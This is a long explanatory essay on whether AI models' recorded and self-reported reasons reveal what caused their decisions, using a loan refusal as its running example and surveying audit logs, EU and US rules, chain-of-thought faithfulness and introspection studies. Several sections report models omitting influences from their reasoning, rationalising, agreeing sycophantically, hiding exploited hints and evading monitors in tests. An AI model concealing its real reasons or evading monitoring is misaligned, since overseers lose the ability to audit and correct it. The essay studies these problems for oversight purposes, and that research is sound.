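In the running example, an agent investigates why users can't connect to a database. At one step, its intent is to find out which machine is failing. It observes that the third machine has no working listener, the program that accepts connections, and infers that it should drop its original plan and examine that machine. The record also keeps each version of the plan and the explanations the agent rejected.

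Vispute and Kadam's argument for recording reasons at run time resembles the case of the two lending models. One agent might check the listener because it is working through the system layer by layer, and another because it noticed a telltale code in the error message. Both would make the same tool call and leave the same saved state, so Vispute and Kadam want the agent to state its intent when it makes the call.

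However, the agent fills in the field itself, so having a field for reasons doesn't make them any truer. The postcode model could enter "short employment history" under "intent" as easily as it wrote the phrase in the original file. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may rationalise, or may write something plausible but empty because the format requires an entry. The format also doesn't guarantee that the agent recorded its intent before using the tool. In their published example, a single entry holds the intent, the tool's output and the observation, with no separate timestamp for the intent. An agent that writes the whole entry after the tool has run can choose an intent that suits the result.

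Structured fields make some false entries easier to catch. Vispute and Kadam propose programs outside the agent's control that log its tool calls, commands and file changes. A script then compares these logs with the agent's own entries. This would expose an agent that reports a search in Montreal but sends a request for Ashburn, an error they describe from their own deployment. An investigator could also count how often agents that say they intend to rule out a network fault then test the network. But neither check would catch an agent that did what it reported for a different reason. An investigator would also have less to compare for a loan refusal than for a long series of tool calls.

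Vispute and Kadam defend self-reported reasons by comparing them to doctors' case notes and judges' opinions, which are useful in audits even though the people who write them may be mistaken about themselves. This is a fair argument for collecting such reasons. The paper plans to measure their accuracy but doesn't yet report results. In one part of the plan, experts rate the correctness of 50 randomly chosen intents, but Jacovi and Goldberg object that such ratings measure plausibility rather than accuracy. The plan also includes testing whether stated intents match later actions, which seems more informative.

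### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's actions. They set out five conditions, each with a question for the auditor:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log notes a database query but not what the agent asked for or received |
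| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email but not the blocked first attempt or the later approval |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent complied? | The policy requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that gave it the task |
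| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can change an entry unnoticed |

The third condition allows for three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record is not enough to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable in this last sense if checking it requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, however many other events the log holds. In the loan example, a lender might keep the refusal and the stated reason but not the length of employment that the model received. Nobody could then determine from the record whether the refusal broke the twelve-month rule, and a second model can't supply the missing number.

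The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, and the records from the Hugging Face attack had gaps and falsified entries. Protection ranges from none to digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Protection need not slow a system much. In one test reported by Nian and colleagues, software that checked each tool call in advance and signed the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model's answer typically takes one to thirty seconds.

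Repairing a record afterwards is much harder. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. When the testers removed all the agents' names, the method's attribution score was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. Even this modest result is possible only if someone built in the signal beforehand.

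All five conditions concern actions such as tool calls, approvals and handovers, and Nian and colleagues expressly exclude the model's internal states. A record that met every condition could show that this model refused this applicant, that the refusal broke the twelve-month rule and that a particular department had deployed the model. It might still not show whether the employment history or the postcode caused the refusal.

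### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act treats keeping logs separately from giving explanations. Article 12 requires automatic recording, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise, and financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires. A company that deletes its logs after the minimum period could have none left when someone complains. Neither article specifically requires a log of the model's reasons.

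When certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output significantly affect people, Article 86 gives them the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender might try to comply by explaining that the model recommended refusal, that an employee confirmed it and that employment history was the main reason. The article does not expressly require anyone to test whether employment history led the model to recommend refusal.

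The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed. It is outside the chapter that contains the logging duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which that chapter defines.

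The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that these are still under negotiation.

The US duty to disclose the factors actually considered comes closer to requiring disclosure of the cause, and it is still in force. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in effect since 21 July 2026, changes three other parts of the regulation. The CFPB withdrew several guidance documents in 2025, but the duty rests on the regulation and its official commentary.

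One of the 2026 changes does affect the postcode example. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that, under the new rule, the Act does not cover disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. A lender whose model refuses people by postcode may therefore be safer from a disparate impact claim under the Act, but it must still give the postcode as a reason if it was a principal one. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* reports that the CFPB has also removed denial reasons from the data it requires on small-business loans, so stated reasons will be harder to compare across lenders in one area.

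The US rule assumes that the lender knows which factors affected the decision. A lender using a conventional scoring system can work this out from the formula, but one using a language model may have only the words "short employment history". If the lender copies those words into the notice, it is itself claiming that the model's stated reason caused the decision.

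## Whether the recorded reasons drove the decision

A second model that gives "short employment history" as the cause of the refusal is correct only if the first model recorded its real reason. If the postcode caused the refusal, the second model has quoted the file accurately but named the wrong cause. The reliability of any reconstruction that treats recorded reasons as evidence of the cause therefore depends on how often those reasons are the real ones. Ordinary records don't show this, so researchers introduce a cause themselves in order to know what it is.

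### The planted-cue test

The usual experiment adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. With the loan file, it would work like this:

1. Give the model an application and note its decision. Suppose it approves the loan.
2. Give it the same application with one extra sentence, such as "A senior underwriter thinks we should refuse this one."
3. Keep the case only if the decision changes to a refusal.
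4. Read the reasoning from the second run and check whether it gives the underwriter's opinion as an influence.

If the reasoning discusses only the applicant's fourteen months in the job, it omits what changed the decision. The test's faithfulness rate is the share of changed decisions in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Most studies use multiple-choice questions with a hint that points to one answer.

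*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. Their hints included attributing an answer to an authority and arranging the example answers in a pattern. They systematically shifted models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the hints.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a chain of thought is complete. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

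Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these runs for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. A lender would therefore need the rate for its own model, and preferably for the kind of influence it suspects.

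These rates affect what a reader can infer when a record does not mention a suspected influence. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint decided the answer, and suppose the model never mentions a hint that made no difference. In 200 such cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hint would decide the answer in 100, and the reasoning would omit the hint in 75 of those and in all of the other 100. The hint would therefore have decided the answer in 75 of the 175 cases where the reasoning doesn't mention it, or 43%. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

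| Model | Reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | Chance that the hint decided the answer if the reasoning omits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 38% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 9% |

For the first three models, the lack of any mention of the hint is very weak evidence that the hint did not decide the answer, but for the last model it is fairly good evidence.

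The rates are inexact because someone has to judge whether a passage acknowledges a hint or merely repeats it. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. The first two rows of the table come from a different study than the last two, so small differences between the two pairs mean little.

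Chance is another complication, because a model that samples its answers may have picked the hinted one even without the hint. Young set the sampling randomness to zero. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) instead uses a score that allows for chance. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 40 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 runs with it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of the 80, so a monitor (a model that reads the reasoning) gets the full score if it attributes 40 of them to the hint. This avoids penalising reasoning for omitting a hint that made no difference. But the score compares only totals, so a monitor that picked the wrong 40 runs would score the same.

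### Influences that nobody planted

Prompts rarely contain a hint that gives away the answer, so a model might learn to mention such hints without becoming more open about its other reasons. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Hase and Potts rewarded models for writing reasoning that let another model, the simulator, predict how they would answer a changed version of the question. In the hint setting, the changed version was the same question without the hint. If the reasoning misled the simulator, the model being trained rewrote it to state the hint's influence explicitly, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten text.

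This worked well for hints. On a set of logic problems, the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she doesn't think it was. Before training, the model agreed with her without giving her opinion as a reason. After training, its reasoning contained an argument that she was wrong, followed by the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

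Hase and Potts also tried general variations on a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. The main gain was about 2 points here, compared with about 35 in the hint setting. The two settings use different measures, and on general variations the simulator already did well from the model's answers alone, which left less room to improve. Even so, on two of the four datasets the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from the reasoning. The researchers also saw no transfer between the two settings.

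Hints that argue against an answer were also difficult. Training raised the monitor's score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. This could be a problem for lenders, because a loan refusal depends heavily on considerations against the applicant, although these results come from exam questions. Hase and Potts also tried several prompts that asked for honest reasons, and the best scored 25 points below training.

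In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions more like the one in the loan file and planted no hint about the answer. They had a language model suggest details that might affect loan, hiring and admissions decisions, and compared decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one such detail. In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, and as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it.

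A second model that received only the refused application would find a real figure and a standard argument about debt, and would probably report the debt as the cause. It would have no reason from the file to check the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. The average effect is small, so religion may have decided few of these cases.

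### Explanations that come with the answer

The results so far mostly concern the chain of thought, which many customers never receive. The explanation in the final answer appears to leave out more. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets the gap as evidence that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, a lender that stores only the final answers loses most of the acknowledgements.

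Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, built a benchmark that includes mismatches between a model's reasoning and the explanation that follows it. In one example, a model works out a result that is not among the options, supposes that the question contains a typo, and then presents option A as the correct answer based on the information provided. A second model could catch this if the record included the reasoning, but the answer alone would show only a confident solution.

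Yang and colleagues also found that such mismatches became more common when they had models skip reasoning or keep it within a token budget. Customers often limit reasoning to save money, and may get less reliable explanations as well as shorter records.

Checking the details in an explanation may not help much either. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to read computer code and produce both structured claims about it, such as its running time, and a prose explanation. One example was a selection sort, which repeatedly searches the rest of a list for its smallest element. The structured claims correctly gave a running time that grows with the square of the list's length, but the prose described adding up a list in a single pass. Across the reviewed examples, the prose gave the correct running time in about 18% of cases, compared with the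 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

The correct information was present inside the model, since a simple classifier could recover nearly all of the structured claims from the activations over the explanation, but the text of the explanation did not reflect them. Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that they partly built in this mismatch by training the models on code paired with explanations of other code. They also use "unfaithful" in a limited sense, to mean that the prose and the structured claims describe different algorithms. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often commercial models produce unfaithful explanations, but it does show that the prose in a record can be wrong even when the fields beside it are correct. For example, a record can accurately list "months in current job: 14" and still give a false account of how the model used that figure.

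### Putting a stated reason to the test

If a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate is that the profile lacks some fact, a researcher can test that reason by adding the fact and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with open models answering questions about films and people. The models saw several candidate answers with short profiles, chose one, and then named a candidate they had ruled out and the fact its profile lacked.

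One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi tried four changes, each in a separate run:

- a sentence giving a date for the director's death, added to the rejected film's profile
- an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, added to the same profile
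- the sentence about the death, added to a third film that the model had not mentioned
- the irrelevant sentence, added to the third film.

Only the first change made the model switch to *The Hole in the Wall*. The new sentence was false, since Rastogi had adapted it from another film's profile. This doesn't affect the test, because the sentence supplied the information the model had flagged as missing.

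Other results were less clear. In the main run, with three models and four candidates per question, 25 items moved to the rejected candidate only when Rastogi supplied the missing fact, and 7 only when he added the irrelevant sentence. The odds ratio is 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the result holds after correction for the number of tests. But the two sentences had different effects in only 32 of about 380 items. With three other models the split was 10 to 6, which could easily be chance.

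The location of the new sentence also mattered. When each question had six candidates, the irrelevant sentence alone changed the decision on 36 items only when it was in the rejected candidate's profile, and on 9 only when it was in the third candidate's. The candidate a model names as rejected is often its second choice, so almost any change to that profile may alter the decision. The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in how naturally they fitted the profile, and the main effect was weaker among the pairs most similar in fit. Rastogi concludes that whether the stated reason caused the original decision is "still unknown".

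The counterfactual test on the loan file has the same limit. If a longer time in the job led to an approval, employment would have mattered in the second run, but the model might still have written its original three words for another reason.

About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were false because the profile contained the fact that the model listed as missing. A second model with the full input can catch such errors without running an experiment.

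Another test of whether written reasons matter is to change when the model writes them. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer a housing survey as if they were US residents with a given political party and housing situation. The main questions were about support for affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. Each model answered matched prompts with a choice alone, with a choice followed by a brief explanation, and with the explanation first. The table shows how often the choices made with an explanation differed from those made without one, with 360 comparisons per cell.

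| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Writing the reasons first made a clear difference for Qwen and Gemma. Gemma also became less supportive of the housing, by an average of 0.356 points on a four-point scale. Phi's choices often changed even when the explanation came afterwards. Each answer came from a separate run with some randomness, so much of Phi's 29.7% may be unrelated to the order. Its changes went in both directions about equally often, so they would not have shown up in a comparison of averages.

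The experiment suggests that reasons written before a decision can influence it. It also shows a problem with rerunning the loan file and asking the first model to explain itself before it decides. If the model originally gave its verdict without explaining itself first, the new reasons come from a different procedure, which may produce a different verdict.

### When the model needs its written reasoning

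Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions or short profiles, which a model can often answer without writing anything first. Harder tasks may give more reliable records. A model that can't solve a long problem in one step has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so an auditor who reads the text can see at least some of the steps that led to the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues did so with Claude models and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

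*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives some support to the more hopeful view. Monitorability is roughly how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The paper measures two parts of it: whether a person can follow the reasoning, and whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both on challenging benchmarks. But the postcode model could have written an argument about employment that met both standards. Emmons and colleagues present the measure as a complement to tests in which a model tries to evade monitoring.

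Arcuschin and colleagues raise the related objection that even if a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, the text may leave out some of the information the model used. For example, an agent's notes on a long investigation may faithfully record each calculation but omit why the agent pursued one lead before another. The case for relying on written reasoning is even weaker for a loan refusal, because a model can produce one from a short form in a single word and so may not need to write out any reasoning.

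OpenAI's 2025 work on monitorability separates these questions. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of its evaluations, describes three types:

- Intervention evaluations test whether a monitor can identify an outside influence on the answer, as in the planted-cue test.
- Process evaluations test whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task, such as the theorems behind a physics answer.
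- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response.

A model could do well on the second type and badly on the first. Its reasoning would then reliably show how it solved a physics problem, but not whether a user's opinion had swayed it. For the loan complaint, the intervention results would be more useful to request.

Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths.

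Astra evaded monitors in some tests where it was instructed to. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The company has seen no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That inference fits the argument about hard tasks, but it is not reassuring for decisions as simple as the loan refusal. OpenAI also concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

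Astra's design has added to the concern. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune cites worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, a lender's records could include everything a future model writes but very little of its reasoning.

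## Whether a second model explains a decision as well as the model that made it

If the record contains little of the first model's reasoning, a lender may prefer to ask that model to explain its decision. The lender can ask in the same session, right after the refusal, while the application and the answer are still in the model's input. It can also give the stored file to the same model in a new session six months later, or to a different model.

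If the lender resends exactly the same text, the first model computes almost exactly what it computed before, even six months later. But the text often changes. A stored file may lack the original instructions or the chain of thought, and the first model then reads the record much as a second model would, although it still has the weights that produced the refusal. If asked in the same session, the first model may also be able to use reasoning that the lender holds only in encrypted form and can't show to a second model.

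Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information a model has about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. A correct self-report is not enough to establish it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a model can tell its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. One team reported that a model could name the setting correctly after writing a sentence. Another team found that the answer followed the style of the sentence. After a request for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real one was, and anyone could have made the same guess from the text. A useful test therefore compares the model's self-report with an outsider's guess, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

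### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own output has no special standing. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the software produces the explanation by running the model again, token by token. A real report on how the answer came about would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind it. If the model can't consult these while it writes, its explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but in Sarkar's view the explanation is no better grounded.

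Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they seem to describe. Sarkar considers even "post-hoc rationalisation" too generous a term, since it implies that the model looked back on something. The texts can still help people think critically about an answer, and Sarkar suggests that a chatbot should give arguments for and against its answer, with a warning that these arguments don't explain how it produced the answer.

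The argument depends on the claim that the model can't consult its earlier activations. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, use these intermediate results from earlier tokens when they compute later ones. So an explanation written in the same session can depend on the computation behind the answer as well as on its visible words, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

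In an Anthropic experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but first added the activation pattern for "bread" at a point before the word appeared. This time, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text did not explain the difference, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations.

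This counts against Sarkar's claim, at least for one simple kind of question. The result is not very reassuring, though, because the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified a planted concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings, and Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm. It is also much easier to say whether a model meant to write a word than to say why it refused a loan.

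A model might also explain its decision correctly without using its earlier activations. The same weights produce both the refusal and the explanation, so if a model regularly refuses people with short employment histories, its explanation might correctly describe that pattern, much as a loan officer can describe her habits without remembering a particular file. Sarkar would not count this as an account of the mechanism, but it could be enough for an applicant who is deciding whether to wait another year.

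If Sarkar is right that self-explanations have no special standing, the first model should explain its decision no better than an equally capable second model that sees the same input and answer. Testing this requires a way to score explanations.

### Scoring an explanation by what it helps to predict

One such score is simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. In the loan example, the observer knows that the model refused an applicant with fourteen months in the job, and has to predict its decision on the same application with forty months. The stated reason, "short employment history", suggests an approval. That prediction would be right for the tenure model from the earlier thought experiment but wrong for the postcode model, which would refuse again. The two models left identical files, but their explanations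 would get very different scores over many such pairs of applications.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose an observer predicts 70% of a model's decisions correctly without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed 30% of the errors. The same gain from 85% to 94% would give an NSG of 0.60, because there were fewer errors to remove. An NSG of 0 means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means that they made the predictions worse.

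An explanation can score well by predicting a model's decisions on related inputs without identifying their cause. For example, if a model decides by postcode and nearly everyone in one postcode has a low income, an explanation based on income will predict the model's decisions quite well. The score is more informative when the related inputs vary income and postcode separately, for instance by pairing the same postcode with a high income.

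### What 18 models' explanations were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. Except in the dilemmas, the two inputs in a pair were real cases that differed in at most two features. Each model answered a question about the first input and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for the second input, once without the explanation and once with it.

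Every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives the results for one model from each family. The last column is the share of pairs for which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which the paper calls highly misleading.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
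| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The best explanations thus removed about a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would give an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. By that estimate, randomness accounts for less than half of the remaining errors.

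Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight and kill four men, or making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car go straight, and explained that when the number of deaths was equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader of that explanation would have expected the car to go straight again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but GPT-5.2 made it swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. However, the definition of "highly misleading" includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without any explanation, so the explanation did not necessarily cause the mistake.

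The results varied widely by subject. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored −30.4%. A lender can't assume that a model whose explanations are useful on medical questions will explain loan refusals equally well.

Explanations also helped less when the predictor was more capable. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them, so a capable second model may predict a first model's decisions rather well from the inputs and answers alone.

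Part of the gain had little to do with insight into the model. When the answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have reduced this error, whoever wrote it.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

To test whether it matters which model wrote an explanation, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family. The advantages in the last column are calculated from unrounded figures.

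| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Advantage in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did in every family, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence against Sarkar's view that a model's own explanations have no special standing. But the advantage is small, since other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG that the models' own did. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore not specific to the model that made the decision.

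One staff turnover case shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the case so that the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, the two models disagreed. All five predictors got the new answer right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

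Each outsider in this comparison had answered the same question as the first model, given the same answer, and explained its own choice. The researchers then presented that text as an explanation of the first model's answer. They didn't ask the outsiders why another model had decided as it did, or show them the first model's reasoning. The study therefore doesn't test a second model that has the first model's chain of thought. It doesn't quite test one that has only the input and the answer either, because a model asked to explain another model's decision might consider several possible reasons instead of giving its own.

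Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged access. They consider whether it could come only from the hidden reasoning, which the first model could read and the outsiders could not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had an advantage, though theirs was the smallest. GPT-5.2 also had a larger advantage with its reasoning switched off (8.9 points) than with it on (4.7 to 6.6 points).

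A more modest interpretation is that models tend to weigh different factors, and each model's explanations may reflect its own tendencies. An outsider who had studied thousands of GPT-5.2's decisions might also know, without access to its activations, that it gives weight to time in the job. Researchers have to give the outsider this kind of knowledge to test for privileged access in the strict sense.

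### Explainers trained on the same evidence

The usual method is to train two models on the same facts about one model's behaviour. One trainee is the model itself and the other is a different model. If the model itself still explains its behaviour better, it presumably has information that the training data did not supply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found such an advantage for models predicting their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, while Song and colleagues found none for judgements about whether sentences are grammatical. Three more recent studies also disagree:

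- Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, find an advantage for the model itself.
- Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, find one too.
- Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, find no consistent one.

| Study | What the explainer has to state | The outside explainer |
| --- | --- | --- |
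| Li and colleagues | What an internal feature responds to, and how the answer changes after an edit to the activations or the input | A different model trained on the same explanations |
| Guo and colleagues | Whether and how the answer changes without a cue such as a hint | A fresh copy of the model's starting version, trained on the changed model's explanations |
| Zeng and colleagues | How likely an edit to the prompt is to change the answer | A different model trained on the same kind of question |

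Two of the tasks that Li and colleagues set involve activations, which a second model with only a text record doesn't have. Their third task is closer to the loan file. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer models had to state whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Without training, Qwen3-8B got this entirely right for 8.9% of questions. After training, it did so for 83.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, did so for 58.1%.

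Guo and colleagues mainly compare a model with its earlier self. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour. Its behaviour still shifted somewhat, so some of the explanations it had learned were no longer accurate. In these cases, the explanations it gave after training matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals of requests, even though it had not been trained on explanations of the new behaviour.

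In another test, a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B was trained on explanations of the changed model's behaviour. It matched that behaviour 78.5% of the time, less often than the changed model did when explaining itself. The two models were very closely related, and a model from another company might have done worse still.

Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen model on explanations that all described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while keeping the model's behaviour close to the original Qwen's. The correct explanations for Qwen and Llama agreed on only 53% of examples. Even so, the trained model's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. A second model trained as an explainer could similarly report what it would have done itself, and the mistake would not show wherever the two models agree.

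Zeng and colleagues found that models had no reliable advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained models to estimate how often an edit to a prompt would change an answer, then had Qwen and Llama each do this for the other. Qwen could outperform Llama even at predicting Llama's behaviour. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, models did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour is its own.

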